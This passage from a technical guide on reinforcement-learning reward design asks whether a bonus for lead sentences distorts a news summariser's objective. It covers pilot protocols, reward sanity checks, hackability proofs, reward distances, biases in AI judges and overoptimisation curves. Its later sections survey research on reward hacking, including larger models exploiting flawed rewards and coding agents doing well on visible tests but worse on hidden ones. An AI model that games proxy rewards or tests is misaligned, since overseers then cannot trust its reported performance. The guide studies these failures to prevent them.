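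Both gains are smaller than the standard deviations between the two original runs, which were 0.39 and 0.57 points. Two runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true value runs from just under half the estimate to 32 times it. Doubling the reward may have helped, but these results aren't enough to show whether it did.

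In the mathematics runs, the model with the highest reward did not have the highest accuracy. This comparison is between models, so it doesn't test the size of a bonus, but it is another reason not to judge a pilot by its total reward.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth*, trained a model to recognise emotions in video and set six reward weights by a coarse grid search on validation data. The accuracy reward had a weight of 4.0, and the other five had weights between 0.5 and 2.0. When they removed rewards one at a time, the score fell from 43.0 to 40.3 without the reward for citing hypotheses and to 38.4 without the accuracy reward. They kept the format reward in all these runs because removing it gave high scores but risked a gradual breakdown of the output's structure. That can be a sensible reason to go against a pilot's results, as long as the designer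 states it openly and later checks whether the breakdown happens.

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison for choosing weights. In *MedCaseAgent*, they trained a model to plan medical case reports, using six reward weights chosen by judgement. Four rewards for content and evidence had weights of 0.2 each, and two for formatting and images had weights of 0.1 each. They then retrained from the same starting point with four other sets of weights. One set gave no weight to the "source reward", which is given when the model's literature searches find the published article about the same patient.

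| Weights | Patient facts covered | Image placement | Novelty recognised | Report quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.30 | 74.12 | 59.08 | 67.23 | 71.68 |
| All equal | 85.08 | 73.95 | 58.21 | 66.47 | 70.93 |
| More on retrieval | 84.79 | 72.49 | 60.02 | 66.48 | 70.95 |
| More on quality and images | 83.25 | 74.63 | 57.85 | 66.86 | 70.65 |
| No source reward | 84.26 | 73.91 | 55.78 | 65.37 | 69.83 |

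The four sets of weights that keep the source reward differ by at most 1.03 points on average. Chu and colleagues report one figure for each set and no spread between repeated runs. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.5 points, four equally good sets would differ by that much by chance, so the default's lead is weak evidence that it is the best set. Tripling the weight on images raised image placement by only half a point.

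The result for the source reward is stronger. Without this reward, the average was 1.85 points below the default and 0.82 points below the worst of the other sets. Novelty recognition, which is not one of the six rewards, fell by 3.3 points. Setting the reward to zero was the most informative part of the comparison, but that result also needs repeated runs.

The full training run took about 192 GPU-hours, so training five times with each of the five sets could take up to 4,800 GPU-hours.

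The designer can run a quicker check before any training. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose captions for cartoons, with bonuses for style and for reasoning based on what the picture shows. They gave these bonuses only when the chosen caption was correct. They report that when either bonus was above 80% of its maximum, the answer was correct in more than 70% of cases. That figure is useful only when compared with the overall share of correct answers, since a model that is right 70% of the time anyway would produce much the same result. For a lead bonus, the designer can compare human ratings of existing summaries that do and don't include the opening. If the ratings are the same, there is little reason to run a pilot.

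### A pilot protocol

The numbers below assume a spread of 0.243 points and a designer who wants to detect a gain of 0.5.

1. Choose a quality measure that doesn't include the bonus. Blind human ratings are best. ROUGE is cheaper, but it measures quality less well.
2. Decide on the smallest gain worth having and write the stopping rule before the first run. For example, adopt the bonus only if the 95% interval for the gain lies entirely above zero in the main genre and rules out a loss of more than 0.5 points in a second genre. Otherwise use no bonus.
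3. Set that second genre aside and keep it out of training and tuning. If the summariser will handle only one genre, hold out a different publisher instead.
4. Train five times without a bonus, using the algorithm, KL penalty, normalisation and length of the real run. Calculate the spread and the number of runs that the final comparison needs. If that number is unaffordable, stop and leave the bonus out.
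5. Choose four other sizes, such as 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, so that they lie on both sides of the typical switching threshold between good summaries of the same article.
6. Train twice with each size. Track the share of lead sentences throughout, and if it is still climbing at the end, don't assume that a longer run will level off.
7. Take the smallest bonus whose average score is within one standard deviation (0.243 points) of the best. With two runs per size, differences of that order are common by chance.
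8. Train five times with that bonus and five times with none, using new random seeds, and score both versions in both genres. Ignore all earlier scores. This brings the total to 23 runs.
9. Apply the stopping rule once, without adding runs, sizes or measures after seeing the result. A designer who tests after each of five equal batches of runs, and stops at the first significant difference, will find one about 14% of the time when none exists, instead of 5%. If the bonus passes, use it in the full run and audit the finished summariser separately.

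## Check whether the bonus has distorted the objective

A bonus distorts the objective when it makes the trained summariser serve its readers worse, even though the total reward goes up. Reading the trained summariser's output isn't enough to detect this, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Suppose a user likes outcome A best, then B, then C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. A program trained on this reward chooses A and looks perfect. If A later becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the worst of the three. The distortion from a lead bonus can go unnoticed in the same way if the test articles all have strong openings. Nor does bad output prove that the reward is bad, because the program may have failed to learn from a good one. The designer should therefore check the reward before training and the summariser afterwards.

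### Eight questions to ask about the reward

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight sanity checks for rewards. Here we apply them to a lead bonus.

| Question | For a lead bonus | If the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a method as well as a result? | Yes, unless readers want the opening for its own sake | Keep the bonus separate, and use a form that leaves the best summary alone |
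| Does it rank outputs as people do? | Compare its rankings of summaries with readers' | Lower or remove the bonus |
| Does it accept the right amount of risk? | How sure must the program be of a later sentence to choose it over the opening? | Lower the bonus |
| Does it have loopholes? | Can an opening anecdote earn more than the key fact? | Attach a condition on content |
| Does it leave anything out? | ROUGE barely measures factual accuracy | Add a measure |
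| Does it count anything twice? | ROUGE already rewards good openings | Drop the bonus |
| Did trial and error set it? | The size may suit only one algorithm | Retest after any change of algorithm |
| Is the description complete? | Size, feature, normalisation, KL penalty, length limit | Write them all down |

Knox and colleagues count failing any of the first four questions as a flaw and failing any of the rest as a warning. A fixed lead bonus that is only a hint fails the first question by design, so its designer needs a good argument that it is safe.

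They tried the checks on 19 papers about self-driving cars. Thirteen of the papers clearly used rewards for driving habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as for results. For nine of the reward functions, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, and seven gave the crash the higher total. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't realistically do such checks by hand in a domain as complex as driving. Summaries are easier to check, since a person can read two in a minute, but the checks still miss any problem that nobody thinks to ask about.

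### Have people rank pairs of summaries

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison with people's rankings into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is a complete course of action, which for a summariser means a finished summary. People say which summary in each pair is better, and the designer counts the pairs on which the reward agrees with them ($P$) and disagrees ($Q$):

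$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only in people's judgement. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In one example, a reward gives a safe drive 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one drive in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, though most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches people's preferences on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

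A designer can check a bonus by calculating the score with and without it. Suppose readers compare 100 pairs and the main reward agrees with them on 70, for a score of 0.40. Adding a bonus of 0.05 reverses the ranking of 20 pairs, and readers agreed with the main reward on 16 of those. The total reward then agrees with readers on only 58 pairs, and the score falls to 0.16. Only the reversed pairs affect the difference, so a designer with few readers can ask them about those pairs alone. If readers had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time. With only ten reversed pairs, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur 11% of the time, which is too often to support a conclusion.

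Both summaries in a pair should come from the same article, because ROUGE scores are higher on some articles than on others. The pairs should also vary. Muslimani and colleagues took their pairs from programs partly trained on different rewards. Before training, a designer can build pairs from the article's first three sentences, the extract closest to the reference, and some extracts made only of sentences from late in the article. In a small simulated world, scores based on 12 trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200, but news articles vary far more than that world.

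There is some evidence that the score helps people choose rewards. Eleven practitioners compared pairs of rewards in the hunger-and-thirst world that Booth and colleagues had used. They chose the reward that trained better programs 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. In place of an expert's ranking, the study used one based on the world's exact true score, which no summariser has.

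In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners themselves tuned eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the score, and programs trained with their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. For the five who did not see it, the figure was 20%. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the score, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

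If adding the bonus lowers the score, you can reduce it until the drop disappears. The check can't detect problems with kinds of summary that the sample doesn't include.

### State the exchange rate

A bonus determines how much quality a summariser can give up to earn it, and designers should express that amount in terms an editor can judge. Suppose the main reward is ROUGE-1, and the summary and the reference each have 50 words. Each extra matching word adds 0.02, so a bonus of 0.05 per lead sentence makes one lead sentence worth two and a half matching words, and three worth seven and a half. An editor can then judge whether including another lead sentence is worth losing the words "not guilty".

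The price can also be expressed as a risk, as Knox and colleagues did for cars. Say a summary with the opening sentence scores 0.38. Replacing that sentence with a later one gives 0.48 if the later sentence holds the key fact and 0.34 if it doesn't. If $p$ is the chance that it does, the replacement is worth making when

$$0.34+0.14\,p>0.38$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 29%. A bonus of 0.05 for the opening raises the right-hand side to 0.43 and the threshold to 64%. The program should now leave out a later sentence that is more likely than not to hold the key fact.

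For cars, the equivalent threshold is the crash rate at which driving becomes no better than staying parked. For all nine rewards, this threshold was at least as high as the crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of the rewards was for a racing game.

If an editor wouldn't accept the trade-off, the bonus is too large. The exchange rate doesn't show how often such trade-offs will arise, so the next step is to look at real articles.

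### Find the highest-reward summary and read it

Ignoring order, a 12-sentence article has 220 possible three-sentence extracts and a 30-sentence article has 4,060, so a computer can score them all quickly. For each article, the designer finds the highest-scoring extract with and without the bonus, reads both, and records whether the bonus changed the winner and how much the main reward fell as a result. Ryang and Abekawa's comparison used an exact solver for the same purpose, and the highest-scoring summaries it found were worse than the learner's.

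There are too many possible abstractive summaries to list, but a designer can sample a few hundred from the starting model and rank them by reward. This sample may miss high-reward summaries that the starting model almost never writes but that training later finds. Even a complete search would show only which summaries score highest, and the trained model may not produce those. If the bonus makes the top-ranked summaries worse, the designer can reduce it, limit it to one lead sentence per summary, or add a gate.

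### No bonus passes the strictest test

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can rule out exploitation of a stand-in reward altogether. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where $J$ is a policy's average reward. In other words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

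Some stand-in rewards can't be hacked as long as the program always acts in a fixed way. Suppose a robot's owner values three clean rooms equally. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, but one that counts the attic and the bedroom equally is not. This second reward becomes hackable too once the robot can choose between plans at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when random policies are included, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value.

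RL summarisers choose summaries at random. The earlier summaries A, B and C have main rewards of 0.40, 0.44 and 0.43, and contain three, one and no lead sentences. With a bonus of 0.01 per lead sentence, their totals are 0.43, 0.45 and 0.43, so no summary scores above one with a higher main reward. But a policy that writes A half the time and B half the time has an average total of 0.44 and an average main reward of 0.42, while always writing C gives 0.43 on both. Switching from C to the mixture therefore raises the total and lowers the main reward. For these three summaries, some mixture of A and B has this effect however small the bonus is.

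This doesn't make every bonus harmful. Skalse and colleagues stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The main reward is an imperfect stand-in too, so it is almost certainly hackable without any bonus. The possible loss also shrinks as the bonus gets smaller, because the earlier limit of $3b$ applies to changes of policy too. But the proof does rule out certifying a bonus as safe by reasoning about the reward alone. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the possible policies or the amount of training, and testing the trained policy before using it.

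*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to a stand-in that correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's outputs, and it counts that stand-in as hackable if its best policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the main reward is the true one and the starting model, which serves as the reference policy, writes A, B and C equally often. At a bonus of 0.01, the correlation is 0.69 and B has the highest total. B's main reward of 0.44 is above the starting average of 0.423, so the bonus passes. At 0.05, the correlation is −0.72, so the total isn't a reasonable stand-in.

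### Measure the distance between two rewards

EPIC, the measure that Gleave and colleagues proposed, expresses the difference between two rewards as a number from 0 to 1. It first removes any effect of potential-based shaping. For a summariser that receives one total per summary, that just means subtracting each article's average reward. It then converts the correlation $\rho$ between the rewards into a distance:

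$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Across A, B and C, the distance between the main reward and the total is 0.39 at a bonus of 0.01 and 0.93 at 0.05.

The result depends heavily on which summaries the designer includes. Adding a terrible fourth summary, with a main reward of 0.10 and no lead sentences, lowers the distance at 0.05 from 0.93 to 0.16. The bonus still puts A ahead of B, but both rewards are very low for the new summary, and this dominates the correlation. The sample should therefore consist of good summaries that compete with each other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC can apply a learned reward to inputs unlike those the reward was trained on, where its values are inaccurate. Random extracts could cause this problem for a reward model trained on fluent summaries.

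*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. A small distance limits how much true reward a program can lose by training on the wrong reward, relative to the full range of possible rewards. A large distance means some policy change would do serious harm. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks, one STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. But estimates from samples can be far off. In a robot-arm task, two equivalent rewards came out about 0.9 apart instead of zero, although the method still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order.

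A designer who knows the size of the bonus gains little from either measure, because the $3b$ limit is simpler. The measures are more useful for learned rewards, or for reward code too complicated to analyse by hand. Comparing the total with the main reward can't show whether the main reward reflects what readers want.

### Log the main reward and the bonus separately

During training, the designer should record the main reward and the bonus separately on held-out articles, before any normalisation. The table shows two invented runs on different collections, both with a bonus of 0.05 per lead sentence.

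| Updates | Healthy: main | Healthy: bonus | Healthy: total | Distorted: main | Distorted: bonus | Distorted: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.360 | 0.050 | 0.410 | 0.360 | 0.050 | 0.410 |
| 200 | 0.390 | 0.060 | 0.450 | 0.390 | 0.075 | 0.465 |
| 400 | 0.410 | 0.065 | 0.475 | 0.400 | 0.105 | 0.505 |
| 600 | 0.420 | 0.065 | 0.485 | 0.395 | 0.125 | 0.520 |
| 800 | 0.425 | 0.065 | 0.490 | 0.390 | 0.140 | 0.530 |
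| 1,000 | 0.430 | 0.065 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.150 | 0.535 |

In the healthy run, the bonus levels off at 1.3 lead sentences per summary while the main reward keeps rising. In the distorted run, the main reward peaks at update 400 and then falls as the summariser moves towards using three lead sentences in every summary. The distorted run has the higher total reward throughout, so a plot of the total alone would make it look better.

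Real declines can be more abrupt. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which both rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, so frequent logging is useful.

An automatic alarm can help detect distortion. Wang and colleagues flagged a run when its average shaped reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded. The rule gave false alarms on tasks with a steady stream of reward and no clear point of success. Summarisation also has no clear point of success, so a more suitable alarm goes off when the main reward falls below its earlier best by more than its usual fluctuation while the bonus is still rising. The designer can then go back to a checkpoint from before the decline and continue with a smaller bonus or none.

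The logs don't show any drop in summary quality that the main reward doesn't measure. They also don't show the shortfall when the main reward climbs steadily to 0.41 but would have reached 0.43 without the bonus.

### Retrain without the bonus and compare positions

To detect that kind of loss, the designer needs a second summariser trained in the same way but without the bonus, which the final comparison in the pilot protocol already supplies. An average over all test articles can still hide a gain on articles with strong openings and an equal loss on the rest, so the designer should group the articles by where their important content comes, as Grenander and colleagues did. If the bonus gives no clear gain, or the gain comes with a loss that readers would mind, the designer should leave it out.

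The next check is to compare where the content comes from in both summarisers' output and in the references. A large share from the opening shows reliance on position, but it doesn't always lower the score. *Unsupervised Extractive Summarization using Pointwise Mutual Information* (2021) reports that on CNN/Daily Mail an earlier system, PacSum, took 82.3% of its sentences from the article's first three, compared with 21.4% for the paper's own position-free method. PacSum scored higher there but did worse on XSum, where openings are less useful.

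A summariser may favour openings even without the bonus, so the version without it is needed for comparison. *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation* (2023) reports that, in 1,000 news articles, ChatGPT picked sentences that came earlier than those in the best extracts, and that adding examples to the prompt strengthened this tendency.

For abstractive summaries, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* suggests measuring the share of documents whose summary favours the beginning over the middle by at least 5%. Across the models tested, this share was 5.4% to 7.6% for product reviews and 4.0% to 6.1% for media interviews. It can reveal a strong effect in a few documents that an average would obscure.

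The overall shares can match the references even when the summariser is wrong about individual articles. For example, it might use the opening in half of the articles, as the references do, but choose the wrong half. Comparing positions article by article reveals this.

### Move the key sentence

Comparing the positions of selected sentences can't show why a summariser chose them. The opening of a news article is often important, so the designer has to separate the effect of position from that of importance.

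1. Choose about 100 recent articles whose key fact appears in the opening sentence and nowhere else.
2. Make a copy of each and move that sentence to the middle. Leave the other sentences in order, but replace words such as "he" or "the company" where they no longer make sense.
3. Summarise both versions with both summarisers.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which system wrote each summary check whether the key fact is there.

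Some drop is reasonable because a sentence's position in a news article is evidence of its importance. A larger drop with the bonus than without it is a sign of distortion. A second test is to put a trivial sentence at the top of each article and count how often it appears in the summary. Recent articles are best because a language model may have memorised the original opening of an older one.

A preference for whatever comes first can also affect whose views appear in a summary. Ma cites a 2024 study in which summaries of tweets could favour whichever dialect group came first.

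Shuffling all the sentences is a quicker but cruder check. *Conditional Neural Generation using Sub-Aspect Functions for Extractive News Summarization* (2020) describes a summariser that a user can set to favour importance, diversity or position. When the researchers shuffled the sentences in the test articles, its scores dropped sharply on the position setting and much less on the other two. Shuffling also damages the text, so the fair comparison is again with a summariser trained without the bonus.

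If the bonus makes the drop larger, the surest repair is to remove it and retrain.

### Try a genre without strong openings

The same study tested its summariser on meeting transcripts. Favouring position lowered ROUGE-1 there, from 34.8 on the importance setting to 29.7 on the position setting.

Among news datasets, XSum is a useful test because its articles' openings make poor summaries. In *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, the first sentence of an XSum article scores 1.6 on ROUGE-2, less than a fifth of the best extract's 9.0. On CNN/Daily Mail, the opening scores about half as much as the best extract.

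Summarisers trained with and without the bonus will probably both score lower in an unfamiliar genre, so the test is whether the score drops more with the bonus. If it does, the options are to restrict the summariser to the genre it was trained for or to remove the bonus. A summariser that passes in one new genre may still fail in another.

### Get blind human ratings

All the checks on the trained summariser so far use proxies for readers' judgement. In a direct test, readers see an article with one summary from each version, in random order and without labels, and say which would serve them better. The two summaries should be about the same length. The test should include enough articles whose key facts come late, because a random sample of news may contain too few.

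An 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 194 articles, and a preference of 55% to 45% requires about 780. Having several people judge the same article makes each result more reliable but doesn't replace using more articles. Readers can also miss a factual error they have no reason to look up, so the designer should check accuracy separately against the source. If readers prefer the version without the bonus, the designer should go by their preference rather than the ROUGE score.

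### Calibrate automatic judges

Language models can compare hundreds of pairs cheaply, but their verdicts depend on length as well as quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models judge summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. When the researchers kept all the summaries close to a set length, the longer summary's win rate fell to 57%. If a lead bonus makes summaries longer, a model judge may prefer them for their length.

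The order of the summaries affected the verdicts even after the length control. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. Letting them answer "equal" often made their verdicts less consistent, but disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% when they also had to analyse both summaries before judging them on each criterion.

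Even then, the judges were least consistent on informativeness, the quality that matters most for a lead bonus. The median disagreement was 42.7% for informativeness and 4.0% for fluency. A judge could therefore be consistent about which of two summaries reads better but unreliable about which one has the important facts. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their results show the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

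Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine small models judge human-written summaries against machine-written ones. Nearly all the judges chose the machine's version more often when the two summaries shared less wording. As the overlap increased, the verdict depended more often on the order in which the summaries were presented. An audit of a bonus often compares two summaries that differ by a single sentence, and order is likely to matter most in such comparisons.

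Zarei and colleagues found that reversed pairs were barely more similar than the rest, which seems to conflict with this. But nearly all their pairs were very similar. Fang and colleagues covered a wider range of similarity by also asking models to rephrase the human summaries.

Before relying on an automatic judge, the designer should test it on about 100 pairs that people have already rated, and on some further pairs with a known answer, such as a summary and a copy of equal length that omits the key fact. If the judge fails on the known answers, people should do the judging instead. In the audit itself, the designer should run every pair in both orders and count only the verdicts that agree. Neither study tested the strongest current models, which may do better, but the designer can check them with the same test.

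### A worked audit

Suppose a news agency has an extractive summariser with a bonus of 0.02 per lead sentence. All the numbers below are invented.

| Check | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with readers' rankings, 100 pairs | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Main reward of the highest-reward extract | 0.520 | 0.514 |
| Main reward on held-out news | 0.430 | 0.431 |
| Sentences from the first three (best extracts: 35%) | 52% | 71% |
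| Key fact included when at the top | 90% | 96% |
| Key fact included when moved to the middle | 63% | 41% |
| ROUGE on magazine features | 0.310 | 0.292 |
| Readers' choices, 200 articles with early key facts | 96 | 104 |
| Readers' choices, 200 articles with late key facts | 130 | 70 |

The checks before training give only weak evidence of distortion. The bonus reversed the ranking of nine pairs, and readers agreed with the main reward's ranking on six of them, which could easily be chance. The score on held-out news looks fine.

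The bonus makes the summariser more sensitive to where the key fact appears. Moving the fact to the middle lowers its inclusion rate by 27 percentage points without the bonus and by 55 points with it. When the key fact comes late, readers chose the version without the bonus 65% of the time. A split that uneven would arise by chance in fewer than one in ten thousand audits. When the fact comes early, readers favoured the version with the bonus by 104 to 96, which could easily be chance.

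Even if that small advantage is real, the version with the bonus wins only 52% of comparisons on early articles and 35% on late ones, so it loses overall once late articles make up more than about 12% of the agency's output. Removing the bonus is better than reducing it, because even without one the summariser takes 52% of its sentences from the opening, compared with 35% in the best extracts.

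## When a bonus passes early tests and misleads later

A pilot study tests a bonus only on the summaries produced in its own runs. The full run trains for longer, often with a larger model, so it can produce high-reward summaries that never appeared in the pilot.

Suppose one in every million summaries from the starting model exploits a flaw in the scoring. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a training run of 10,400 steps with 512 outputs each, or 5.3 million outputs. A run of that size would have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one such summary, while a pilot of 100 steps would have a 5% chance. Once one appears and scores well, training makes similar summaries more likely.

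A bad kind of summary can also appear in the pilot but too rarely to matter. In an example with three kinds of summary, the bonus is 0.05 per lead sentence and the main reward is assumed to measure quality perfectly.

| Kind of summary | Share at the start | Main reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, no lead sentences | 49.9% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Good, one lead sentence | 50% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Repetitive, three lead sentences | 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.50 |

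The odds formula for training with a KL penalty of strength β gives these averages at the end of ideal training:

| β | Main reward without bonus | Main reward with bonus | Total with bonus | Repetitive summaries with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.395 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.432 | 0.437 | 0.486 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.490 | 0.5% |
| 0.002 | 0.440 | 0.419 | 0.492 | 23% |
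| 0.001 | 0.440 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 98% |

At a β of 0.05, the bonus raises quality by about half a point on a 100-point scale, the size of gain the pilot protocol was designed to detect. It does this by speeding up the replacement of poor summaries with good ones. Under stronger optimisation, no poor summaries remain, and the only way to gain more reward is to replace good summaries with repetitive ones, which score 0.01 higher. Quality then falls below its starting level while the total reward keeps rising.

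### Human preference rose, then fell

Stiennon and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in human preference in 2020. They trained summarisers of Reddit posts against an early version of their learned reward, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains while people's preference for the summaries fell, and eventually people preferred the summaries it scored lower.

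Best-of-N selection draws N summaries from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. In tests with N as high as 2,048, selecting by ROUGE reached its best quality sooner than selecting by a learned reward, and that best was much lower. A designer who adds a lead bonus to ROUGE therefore starts with a main reward that can be optimised only a little before summary quality falls.

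A metric can also become less accurate as the summariser improves. When people compared summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE matched their choices about 57% of the time. For summaries from the model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Agreement measured before training may therefore not hold afterwards, and the designer should measure it again on the trained summariser's output.

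Even the learned reward contained something like an unplanned length bonus. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edit lengthened a summary, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher about as often as other people preferred it. When the edit shortened the summary, the model scored the edited version higher less than 70% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

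### The shape of the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve in more detail. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and a language model then trained on a proxy's scores. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model, a measure of how far training has moved the policy's probabilities. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

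$$R(d)=d\,(a-c\log d)$$

where $a$ and $c$ depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller $c$.

The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/c-1}$. If $a$ is 1, the peak is at 4.5 when $c$ is 0.4 and at 10.3 when $c$ is 0.3. At a distance of 2, both curves are rising and their scores are similar, 1.45 and 1.58. At a distance of 10, the first has fallen to 0.79 and the second has reached 3.09. In the paper's runs without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so if a full run reached a distance of 10, a pilot a fifth as long would stop at about 2.

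Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not change this curve. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. On that evidence, the rows of the β table above also roughly describe successive stages of one long run.

Random error in the proxy could not explain the fall. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, a proxy gain of 0.10 brings an average true gain of 0.05, so the true reward still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data but stop being better once the policy writes very long ones.

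A lead bonus can fail in the same way, even though it involves no learned model. If the starting model seldom uses more than one lead sentence, a designer can observe that summaries with one are better than summaries with none, but cannot infer from this how good summaries with three would be.

DeepSeek saw the pattern while training R1. The score from its learned reward for helpfulness kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, got worse. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that training stage. A faded lead bonus is also limited to part of training, but it applies at the start.

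Recent work adds the amount of evidence behind the reward to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the highest gold score that each could support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training may use. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and so raises the limit by only about 41%. Allowing more divergence than the data can support brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The experiments fitted the predicted dependence on $M$ well, although for the smallest proxy plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected existing outputs instead of training a policy, and they used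 no human judgements. Their formula doesn't cover hand-set bonuses, but a bonus size chosen from a handful of runs also has little evidence behind it.

Quality can rise and then fall under a flawed reward, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which it can also improve steadily, decline at once, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on which outputs the reward's error favours. An error that adds the same amount to every output does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. A lead bonus is therefore harmless for any article whose possible summaries all contain the same number of lead sentences.

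### Wrong weights and sudden changes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and a video game. They made the neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger and recorded whether the true reward fell.

| Flaw in the reward | Number tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
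|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure in place of the goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, but only in part of the area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did the least damage, though nine cases are too few to support a general rule. A lead bonus of the wrong size is a wrong weight if readers want openings for their own sake, but it is closer to the second row if the bonus is only a hint about where the important content is.

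In one simulation of cars joining a motorway, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Small networks learned to merge with only a slight disturbance to the traffic. Larger ones stopped their car on the slip road, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast but left the stopped car's passengers stranded. This sudden fall in performance on the designer's real goal was hard to predict from the small networks' results, so problems with a large summariser may also be hard to predict from a pilot with a small one.

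A reward can pass a test with larger models and still fail with longer training. In the video game, one of the wrongly weighted rewards did no harm as the network grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained for more steps, the true reward first rose with the flawed one and then fell. They also found that most of the flawed rewards correlated positively with the true reward, including some that led to harm. The correlation was weaker in fully trained policies than in policies from the first 1% of training, so a good correlation in a pilot is only mildly reassuring.

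Later evidence on model size is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one environment, models below a threshold size did not visibly exploit the reward. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *SpecBench*, where coding agents wrote 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined them. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, and stronger models' scores fell less on the hidden ones.

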